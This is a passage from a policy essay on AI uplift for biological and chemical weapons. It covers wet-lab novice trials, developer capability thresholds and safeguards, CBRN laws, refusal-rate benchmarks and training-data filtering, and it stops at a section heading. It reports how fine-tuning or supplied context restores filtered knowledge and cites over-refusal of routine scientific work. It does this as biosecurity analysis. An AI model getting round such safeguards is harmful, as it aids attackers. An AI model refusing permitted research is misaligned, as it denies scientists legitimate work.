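AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62. They estimated about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. Their estimate for completing the three core tasks was slightly lower, at 1.32, so multiplying 1.42 by itself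 for each step of a project would overstate the effect.

The trial's biggest weakness is that so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for core success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually got, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

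The trial's other limits could make it overstate or understate what novices can do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial didn't test whether novices could set up a laboratory or get supplies unnoticed. Some tasks were also simpler than the real ones. But participants had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and had just four hours of training in using AI. Two in five of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by copying than by reading.

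The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the study and might have preferred a reassuring answer. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance and kept control of the design, so bias is less of a worry than the small number of successes.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

The trial seemed to support the sceptics, since AI that excelled in written tests hadn't turned beginners into competent laboratory workers. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks to find out why. They concentrated on a task that began with choosing which pieces of DNA to combine, a step participants could do entirely at a computer.

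By the new count, only 29 people tried a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which put the success rate at 21% and looked like a failure of hands-on skill. Many of those 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

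So part of what looked like a skill barrier was a defect in last year's software. The size of that part is uncertain, because the people who chose correctly may have been more able anyway, and better advice might only have led the others to fail at a later step. This was a reanalysis of one task, with no new laboratory work, but it gives a specific reason to expect more uplift from current models. Written tests support the same expectation. In August 2026, SecureBio reported that an unreleased model had outscored every expert it was compared with on troubleshooting virology.

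There is little direct evidence on newer models. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection described a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan a biological weapon project, using either its new model or Kimi K3, a rival's model. Comparing two models, rather than AI with the internet, is a sensible way to test what one more release adds. But the sample was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

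In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the 2025 trial found fivefold uplift. This prediction deserves some caution, because forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in the original trial, five times the actual share. Still, laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs, so a large gain in skill need not produce an equally large gain in attacks.

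### The ranking when only small groups count

When states are included, outside defences are usually ranked strongest for nuclear weapons, then chemical, then biological, largely because of the inspectorates. For small groups alone, nuclear defences still rank first, probably by a wider margin, because a small group can't make fissile material and the failures in Iran and North Korea were failures to restrain governments.

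Outside controls are much less likely to stop a small group from making a radiological weapon than a nuclear one, because radioactive sources are much easier to obtain than fissile material. Controls on radiological weapons may be closer in strength to those on chemical weapons.

Against small groups, controls on chemical weapons lose most of their advantage over controls on biological ones. OPCW inspections do little to stop such groups, which leaves export licences, sales checks and the police. Biology has counterparts to each of these, and from October 2027 the American checks on DNA sold to federally funded laboratories should be stricter than most checks on chemical precursors. Aum's experience also suggests that chemical weapons take less skill to make. Whether biology still has the weakest defences depends mainly on how much of its skill barrier remains as AI improves. If the barrier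 stays intact, chemical weapons may be less well defended than biological ones. Biology clearly has the weakest defences if AI removes most of that barrier, because its official controls have too many gaps.

Where the threat is a small group, weak outside defences justify much stricter AI safeguards for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear weapons, but only a small and uncertain difference between chemistry and biology. A developer that wants much stricter safeguards for biology than for chemistry needs another reason, such as the number of people a contagious disease could kill or evidence that its model helps more with biology.

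## Do AI developers and lawmakers treat biology differently because other defences are weak?

Most large AI developers single out biology and chemistry together, not biology alone. In their main safety policies, OpenAI and Anthropic promise specific safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, but neither makes a matching promise for nuclear weapons. Weak biological controls are only a minor part of their explanations. OpenAI relies more on the strength of nuclear controls, which it gives as a reason to track nuclear capabilities less closely. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have put biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category.

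The companies promise to apply certain safeguards once a model reaches a level of capability set in advance, called a threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies. The companies revise them often, so a threshold can change from one model to the next.

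### OpenAI's two lists

In its first, draft framework, OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as one category. The April 2025 revision split them. A capability now gets the closest tracking only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability and describe a plausible route from it to severe harm. The harm must be severe (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost), new in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

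OpenAI decided that biological and chemical capabilities met all five criteria, and set two thresholds for them. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and must protect the weights from theft. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process through connected laboratory equipment without human help. In that case, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

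Although this category includes chemistry, OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology might therefore get weaker safeguards than it needed. A high biology score also brings in chemical safeguards, which the model might not need.

OpenAI put nuclear and radiological capabilities on a list for further research. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building these weapons, and tests whether they do. But it has no threshold for nuclear capabilities that would oblige it to hold back a release. If a model could meaningfully help with such a weapon, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

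OpenAI therefore treats uncertainty in opposite ways on the two lists. When it can't tell whether a model would help a novice in biology, it may apply safeguards as if the model would. When it can't fully study nuclear capability because the relevant knowledge is classified, it keeps the capability on the list with fewer obligations. Having fewer obligations is reasonable only if something else keeps the nuclear risk low, and OpenAI cites the physical and legal barriers around nuclear weapons. So OpenAI uses the argument from outside defences mainly to justify less precaution where those defences are strong. The argument works well for small groups seeking nuclear weapons, but it doesn't apply to radiological weapons.

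### What happened to Anthropic's nuclear threshold

Anthropic used to set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, as in its policy that took effect in May 2025. According to Anthropic (2026), the company added another threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two weapons thresholds, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its assessments of new models.

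A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons and more capable people, if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists whose help a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes.

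CB-2 has chemical weapons in its title, but Anthropic limits the threshold to weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A chemical attack on that scale is hard to imagine, so in practice CB-2 is close to a biology threshold because of the severity it requires.

At CB-1, Anthropic applies its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include filters that check questions and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security measures to protect the model weights. At CB-2, the company would extend protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early. Anthropic would make this attempt to improve outside defences only at CB-2.

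The policy gives no reason for leaving out nuclear weapons. Anthropic may be relying on controls over fissile material, as OpenAI is, but this is only a guess. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has three threat models, and that the only one about weapons concerns the production of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for automated research is a partial exception because it mentions weapons development as one of several sensitive fields, though for now Anthropic tests only for research on AI itself.

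Anthropic dropped the nuclear threshold from its own policy but, because of California law, still covers nuclear risk in another document. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the one Anthropic wrote to comply covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's policy both had a formal threshold for all four kinds of weapon. Meta and xAI, like OpenAI, concentrated on biology and chemistry. The table gives each company's lowest threshold. The last three rows describe 2025 policies, which may no longer match what those companies do.

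| Developer | Weapons covered | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Meaningful help for a novice making a known weapon | Misuse safeguards before release, and protection of the weights |
| Anthropic | Biological and chemical | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Filters, exemptions for trusted users, jailbreak rewards, security measures |
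| Google DeepMind | All four, as one category | Help for people with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm | A safety case, which the company reviews before general release |
| Meta | Biological and chemical | Significant help towards one of several listed catastrophes | No release until safeguards reduce the risk |
| xAI | Biological and chemical | None based on capability | Filters, and a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

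xAI's approach differs most from the others. It set a limit on how often the model may answer harmful questions, whatever the model can do, so it didn't have to decide whether a dangerous capability was present. That avoids the argument over ruling in and ruling out. The weakness is that a limit of 1 in 20 is equally strict for a model that knows little and a model that could guide someone through a whole project.

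None of the five companies had a threshold for biology alone. They instead distinguish biology from chemistry in which tests they run first and how much damage they consider. Some companies also restrict what their products can do with specialist software. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that company policies are slowing public access to AI agents that use biological AI tools, even as general coding agents make computational biology easier.

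### Decisions made in doubt

The best-known precautionary decisions all started with biology, but the companies applied the resulting protections more widely. Anthropic added ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It later called this a "precautionary decision" and linked it to the model's improving test results. The trial in which participants wrote much better plans with Opus 4 was about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes protections meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on a set of topics the company said would be very narrow. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) described them as precautions against biological and nuclear threats. Under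 Anthropic's present policy, the same doubt about a model would require protections only for biology and chemistry.

A few weeks later, in June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its next models to reach its High threshold in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said it wasn't acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. The company had already put early versions of its safeguards on models such as o3, which it still rated below the threshold. These safeguards included monitors that block unsafe answers, human review of suspicious cases and, in the worst cases, possible reports to the police.

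In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The company treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its governance framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

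By 2026 there was little dispute at Anthropic over whether its models had reached CB-1, the novice threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessments, records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it, and that Anthropic considered the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place. In September the company found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

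The doubt is now about CB-2. Outside reviewers of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of this threshold. But their *Review of the CB risk determination* warned that the same depth of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models, and asked for new tests and more trials with people. For Opus 4 in 2025, being unable to rule out a threshold was enough to trigger protection. If Anthropic applied that rule strictly at CB-2, it would need a more confident finding than "probably falls short".

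The definition of CB-2 changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that until May 2026 it covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams backed by experts. A model must now be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic regards this as a clarification, but it looks like a harder test, since a model could be very useful to a team without replacing its best scientist. Findings from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

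### Which reasons do the companies give?

Three reasons could justify special care with biology: an attack could be unusually severe, AI could be unusually helpful to an attacker, or the other defences could be unusually weak. Of these, the companies cite severity most clearly. OpenAI puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because of the "higher potential severity of biological threats". Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 also emphasises severity.

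Every capability threshold refers to uplift, since each describes how much a model must help and whom. OpenAI, for example, uses the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Uplift explains why a company acts at a particular moment, such as when test scores rise. But it explains why biology should have a stricter rule than another domain only if the company has also measured uplift in that domain and found less. OpenAI uses biology tests to judge chemistry, which makes that comparison difficult.

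AI developers and lawmakers only occasionally mention missing outside defences. The nearest thing to a direct statement is OpenAI's remark about "few available societal safeguards", which appears beside its Critical threshold. The remark is about defences needed after a new pathogen has started killing people, namely vaccines, hospitals and outbreak response, rather than treaties and DNA suppliers, which would have to act earlier. OpenAI came closer to discussing suppliers in June 2025, when it said that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still an obstacle but that "those barriers are not absolute". In the same post, it called for stronger screening of DNA orders and better systems for detecting new pathogens. A year later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) again called for better screening, as part of a broader plan for biodefence.

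Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a different barrier. It covers models that can replace the "scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to new weapons. Anthropic is therefore worried about losing a defence outside AI, but that defence is the scarcity of specialist skill rather than a government control. If Anthropic is right that this scarcity matters most, better inspections or supplier checks wouldn't remove its reason for caution.

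A technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), gives biology priority for four reasons: low cost, ease of concealment, virulence and the capacity to disrupt society. It doesn't list weak controls as a reason. Ease of concealment is the closest of the four, because inspectors would struggle to find a weapon that is easy to hide, but it is a property of the weapon and would remain even if governments hired inspectors.

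Few of these documents support the usual form of the argument that AI safeguards for biology should be stricter because other defences are weak. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic justifies its thresholds by citing the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspectors. The companies may assume some of the argument when they decide which attacks are plausible, but their policies don't prove that they accept it. The argument could still be right even though the policies omit it.

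If outside defences decided how strict a safeguard should be, a company would want to revisit the safeguard whenever those defences got better or worse. Before a release, OpenAI's safety advisers weigh the model's capability, the associated risk, the quality of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The state of DNA screening could influence their view of the risk, but OpenAI doesn't list it as a factor. For its thresholds, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic measures CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so neither baseline changes when a DNA supplier tightens its checks.

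OpenAI and Anthropic do respond to one outside condition, their competitors' behaviour. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic no longer promises to follow all of its recommendations for the industry if other developers don't, because a company that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe. Weak defences elsewhere can therefore lead to either stricter or looser AI safeguards, since a careless DNA supplier makes a safeguard more valuable and a careless AI competitor makes it less valuable.

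### Laws that name all four weapons

Legislators have mostly not drawn these distinctions. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers the risk that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, lists the same four types of weapon.

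The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also treats the four as one risk. The other three risks it requires companies to assess are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

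The minimum harm that each definition sets helps to explain why lawmakers group weapons that companies separate. A chemical attack or a well-placed radioactive source might injure 50 people, so California's definition includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, which fewer chemical or radiological attacks would cause. Anthropic's CB-2 starts at the scale of COVID-19, which almost nothing except a contagious disease could reach. Higher thresholds therefore set biology further apart from the other weapons, however strong or weak the outside defences are.

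SB 53 and the EU code group the weapons together, but neither requires the same safeguards for each. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it assesses and manages these risks, and to follow what it publishes, but lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards. The EU code is stricter, since it requires a company to define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable.

OpenAI's governance framework, written to satisfy both California and EU rules, shows how much room those rules leave developers. Its definition of the risk includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The upper two of its three capability tiers mention only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI states that it principally builds safeguards against those threats. The law names nuclear weapons and OpenAI discusses them, but no tier defines a dangerous level of nuclear capability.

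### A filter for the best-guarded weapon

Anthropic has built a nuclear safeguard that would be hard to justify by the argument from outside defences. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier is meant to tell dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests and was already running on some Claude conversations. The company planned to share the approach with other developers.

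If the difficulty of getting fissile material stops nearly every small group, an AI filter on nuclear weapons questions will prevent few attacks. But a nuclear explosion could kill an enormous number of people, so even a very small chance of preventing one may justify the filter. The filter also blocks little legitimate work, because students and engineers ask about reactors, medical isotopes and the history of the bomb, but few of them need detailed help with weapon design. In biology, the dangerous questions are much closer to ordinary research, so a strict filter blocks more useful work.

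It also mattered that the agency could judge which questions were dangerous without the company having to publish, or even learn, everything behind the judgement. This partly answers OpenAI's point that nobody can fully study nuclear capability outside a classified setting. A government partner can help a company build a filter even when the company can't measure how dangerous its model is.

The test result, like a refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts, is little evidence of how well the filter would stop persistent users. It also doesn't measure how many false alarms the filter would raise in real use, where nearly every nuclear question is innocent. But the project shows that a company can put serious protection on a domain without claiming that the domain's other defences are weak. The project took place while Anthropic's thresholds still included nuclear weapons, and nothing in the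 present policy would require the company to build such a filter for its next model.

### Should every weapon get the same treatment?

The simplest argument for uniform treatment is that one rule is easier to follow and to check. An auditor could ask the same questions about every domain, and a company couldn't reduce its obligations by moving a capability from one list to another. The company also wouldn't have to decide where one domain ends. Ricin, for example, is on the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest list, but the Biological Weapons Convention also covers it because it is a toxin from a living organism. If biology had much stricter filters than chemistry, someone would have to decide which filter applied to ricin.

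Uniform rules would also protect against the weakening of outside defences, which sometimes happens faster than companies revise their policies. Congress let inspections of high-risk American chemical sites lapse, unpaid contributions threatened the OPCW's work, and war ended inspection of Iran's enriched uranium within days. A developer that had matched its safeguards to the strength of any of these controls would have needed to notice the change and respond.

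There is little sign that AI developers treat biology differently because other defences are weak. OpenAI explained in April 2025 why nuclear capabilities needed less tracking, and repeated the explanation in almost the same words in May 2026. Between those dates, inspectors lost access to Iran's highly enriched uranium. OpenAI may have considered this and reasonably decided that the uranium was unlikely to reach the kind of people its safeguards are meant to stop, but it didn't say so.

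It is hard to choose one level of safeguards for every field. If developers applied their biology filters to chemistry, they would refuse many people who make paint, pesticides and medicines for a living. If they applied a lenient nuclear standard to biology, they would remove protection where an attack could do the most damage. Requiring the same standard of proof in every field causes another problem. If a company had to rule out dangerous nuclear capability before releasing a model without safeguards, it would have to keep its nuclear filters on permanently, because it lacks the classified knowledge to rule out that capability alone. That might be acceptable because nuclear filters inconvenience few people, but the same rule in chemistry would inconvenience far more.

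A common minimum seems more defensible than either full uniformity or the present gaps. Each developer would set a threshold for all four kinds of weapon, with at least a basic filter and regular tests, and could add stricter measures for biology because of severity or measured uplift. A developer that relied on outside controls to justify doing less would name those controls and say when it last checked them. OpenAI's explanation already names the controls for nuclear weapons. One more line giving the date would show readers whether the company had checked them again since the inspectors left Iran.

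## Is it better to strengthen AI safeguards or the defences around them?

If DNA suppliers let too many dangerous orders through, an AI safeguard becomes more valuable, but so does fixing the suppliers' checks. The usual argument for stricter AI safeguards in biology leaves out the repair. In the symbols used earlier, the harm that remains each year after a developer adds a safeguard is

H = N × k × q × (1 − a) × L

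Here q is the share of attempts that the other defences let through, and 1 − a is the share that the AI safeguard misses. Cutting either share to a tenth of its present size reduces the harm by the same amount, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

In the invented domain B, where outside defences let through 40% of attempts, one AI-dependent attack succeeds every 25 years. Either an AI safeguard that stopped 90% of attempts or better supplier checks that cut the pass rate from 40% to 4% would reduce that to one every 250 years. But if half of the attackers use an open-weight model with no working safeguards, the AI safeguard reduces successes only to about one every 45 years. The supplier checks still reduce them to one every 250 years, because a supplier sees the order whichever model the customer used. Supplier checks can also stop people who didn't need AI.

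Strengthening both AI safeguards and the defences around them would be better than strengthening either alone, but whichever came second would prevent fewer attacks than it would have on its own, because fewer would remain to prevent. A government or company with a limited budget therefore has to compare what each would cost, how soon it would work, whom it would cover and how long it would last.

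### What each response costs and covers

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of only £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a DNA customer is legitimate, but it also names cost as a major barrier to wider adoption. A law that covered every supplier would at least stop careless suppliers from undercutting the rest on price.

The main drawback of an AI safeguard is that it can hinder people with legitimate questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that almost all of the 52 models it tested answered almost all of the harmless biology questions, and even the most restrictive answered 75%. But *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent, found significant refusal rates on routine tasks. The same systems also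 failed to recognise many of the concealed threats. Tests that use single questions may therefore understate how much strict filters hinder a scientist who wants an AI agent to do a long piece of work.

A company can strengthen or weaken its AI safeguards in weeks, while a screening law takes years to pass but is harder to undo. In the three months before SecureBio published its results, Google added a filter that raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts by almost 30%, without making it refuse more harmless ones. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts.

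AI safeguards and DNA screening both have gaps. In SecureBio's test, the least cautious model refused under 10% of the dangerous prompts, while the most cautious refused nearly all of them. The American DNA screening policy of November 2026 binds only recipients of federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding.

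### What the forecasters expected

The best-known estimate of what the two responses would achieve together comes from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that likelihood would change if AI reached certain abilities, or if governments and companies adopted certain defences. The table gives the median expert's answers, from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, with the equivalent rates added.

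| Assumption | Risk per year | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| None about AI | 0.3% | One in about 330 years |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | One in about 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | One in 80 years |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% | One in 250 years |

The last two rows describe the same scenario with and without defences. The two measures remove about 90% of the risk that AI added. If each epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, this reduction would save an average of 850 lives a year, and a severe pandemic could kill far more. The 0.4% estimate is for both measures together, so we can't tell from it how much either would achieve alone.

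The AI measure in this scenario also goes well beyond filters on a few companies' products, because it combines protection against jailbreaks with a requirement that developers keep the weights of frontier (the most advanced) models closed. Developers still publish the weights of capable models, so the survey is poor evidence that today's voluntary safeguards plus a screening law would bring the risk down to 0.4%.

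### How much weight can forecasts bear?

A survey like this can show what informed people believe and whether they think a particular defence is worth having, but it can't measure the actual risk, because epidemics of this kind are so rare that nobody has a record of predicting them correctly. A median can also hide wide disagreement. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median risk was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the 77 respondents put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. That survey also counted accidental releases, which an AI safeguard against malicious users may do nothing to prevent.

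Forecasters can also be wrong about AI itself. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI wouldn't match the top virology team until after 2030, yet OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the later survey, forecasters instead expected AI to help novices in a laboratory far more than it did. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting that 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters predicted 16%, and the actual figure was 5%. When 65 people answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

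These results suggest some caution about the 1.5% figure. If experts had meant it literally, estimates of the risk should have jumped once AI passed the virology test, but the later group of forecasters, answering after o3 passed it, still gave about 0.3%. The groups and definitions differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but people may react less to an actual test result than they expect to. The forecasts are more useful for showing that experts saw real value in combining the defences than for setting a budget or a safety threshold.

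### How long does a closed model's refusal protect anyone?

The answer depends on how soon an equally capable open-weight model appears. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate was based on an index that combines scores from many tests.

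The true delay may be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap measured at four months would really be nearly eight. None of these estimates measures help with biological weapons. A model could catch up on the average of many tests and still be worse at biology, or it could overtake in biology before it catches up on average.

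Developers of open-weight models train them to refuse some requests, but SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology prompts. SecureBio concludes that the strongest protections on closed models give little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

The main difficulty with relying on AI safeguards to compensate for weaker controls on biological weapons is that refusals may give only four to eight months of protection, even if they stop nearly everyone who uses one company's model. Developers could extend that protection if they found safeguards that still work after a model's weights are released.

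### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Their software scanned every document for terms connected with biological threats. It either removed documents with several such terms or passed them to a second program, which judged whether they were a concern. The stricter version of the filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

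Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of harmless topics used as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore this knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected text. This resistance lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, using about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). Methods that try to suppress knowledge after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

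O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand training steps isn't many, because anyone equipped to do a hundred could probably do many more. They think collecting good training material would be harder. The harmless research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to create. If dangerous material is at least as hard to assemble, filtering would stop many novices but probably not a well-funded team.

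The larger weakness is that the filtered models could still use the missing facts when the researchers supplied them in the prompt, as a search tool might. Another technique partly fixed this, but none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with supplied information. The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters and were weaker than other open models of that size, so the results may not hold for the systems that matter most.

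Later research is more encouraging about larger models. *DETER* (2026) describes work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents became more effective as models grew. If that continues, filtering could be one of the few AI safeguards that improve with scale. But it protects the public only if every developer of the best open-weight models uses it, because an attacker needs just one capable model trained without it.

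### Tools that can't refuse

Refusal training, the most familiar AI safeguard, barely applies to biological design tools. These are AI models, trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, that researchers use to predict or design molecules. Chan and colleagues explain that most of them don't process requests in ordinary language, so they can't identify what a user intends or decline to help.

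Many of the tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. It found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how restricted it was, which suggests that developers mostly don't decide on access by assessing the danger.

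Filtering the training data of biological AI models has had mixed results. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins, and larger models tended to lose more of this ability, but performance on other tasks did not suffer. The paper still calls reliable protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem. The developers of Evo 2, a prominent DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the ability lost as a result. Scale AI, which worked on a similar study with SecureBio and several universities, also warns that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model.

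Instead of releasing a biological design tool's weights, developers can keep them private and give access only to approved users. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) discusses this option and recommends restrictions proportionate to the risk, because the same tools help with vaccines, crops and medicine. Access control can work for the next generation of tools, but developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who uses one of those copies still has to turn the design into something physical, so supplier checks matter more for these tools than for chatbots.

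### What can a few months of delay buy?

Supporters of strict AI safeguards can accept most of this and still argue that delay is valuable in itself. If a new model could help a novice cause an epidemic, withholding that help from the public for four months prevents four months of risk. During that time, DNA suppliers can update their software and health agencies can prepare. Developers can also let trusted defenders use the model first, which Chan and colleagues count as a form of "defensive acceleration".

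The reply is correct. Delay is still worth having even if nobody uses it to build outside defences, though people sometimes claim otherwise, because it gives the world four months without the extra risk. Outside defences determine how dangerous the world is once the delay ends, and they matter so much because delays don't accumulate. If open models are always four months behind, each new ability reaches the public four months later than it otherwise would, however many generations of closed models have refused to provide it.

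Suppose a closed model acquired a dangerous ability at the end of November 2026. If open-weight models lagged by four months, they would have it by the end of March 2027, more than six months before the full American screening requirements take effect in October. Even an eight-month lag would end in July. A four-month lag would last until the requirements took effect only if the ability first appeared in about June 2027 or later, and even then the delay would help only with DNA orders that the policy covers.

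The history of screening gives some reason to doubt that governments will use the time well. Hopkins recounts that in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting. The weakness was public by then, yet screening remained largely voluntary for decades. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that the necessary improvements are not on track to arrive before high-risk AI models are widely available. That judgement looks slightly too gloomy for federally funded American buyers, given the November 2026 policy, but it still fits most of the world.

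A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model could make the delay more useful by telling governments how soon it expects open models to match that ability. Officials would then have a date to work towards, although the estimate might be wrong by several months.

### The letter from the AI companies

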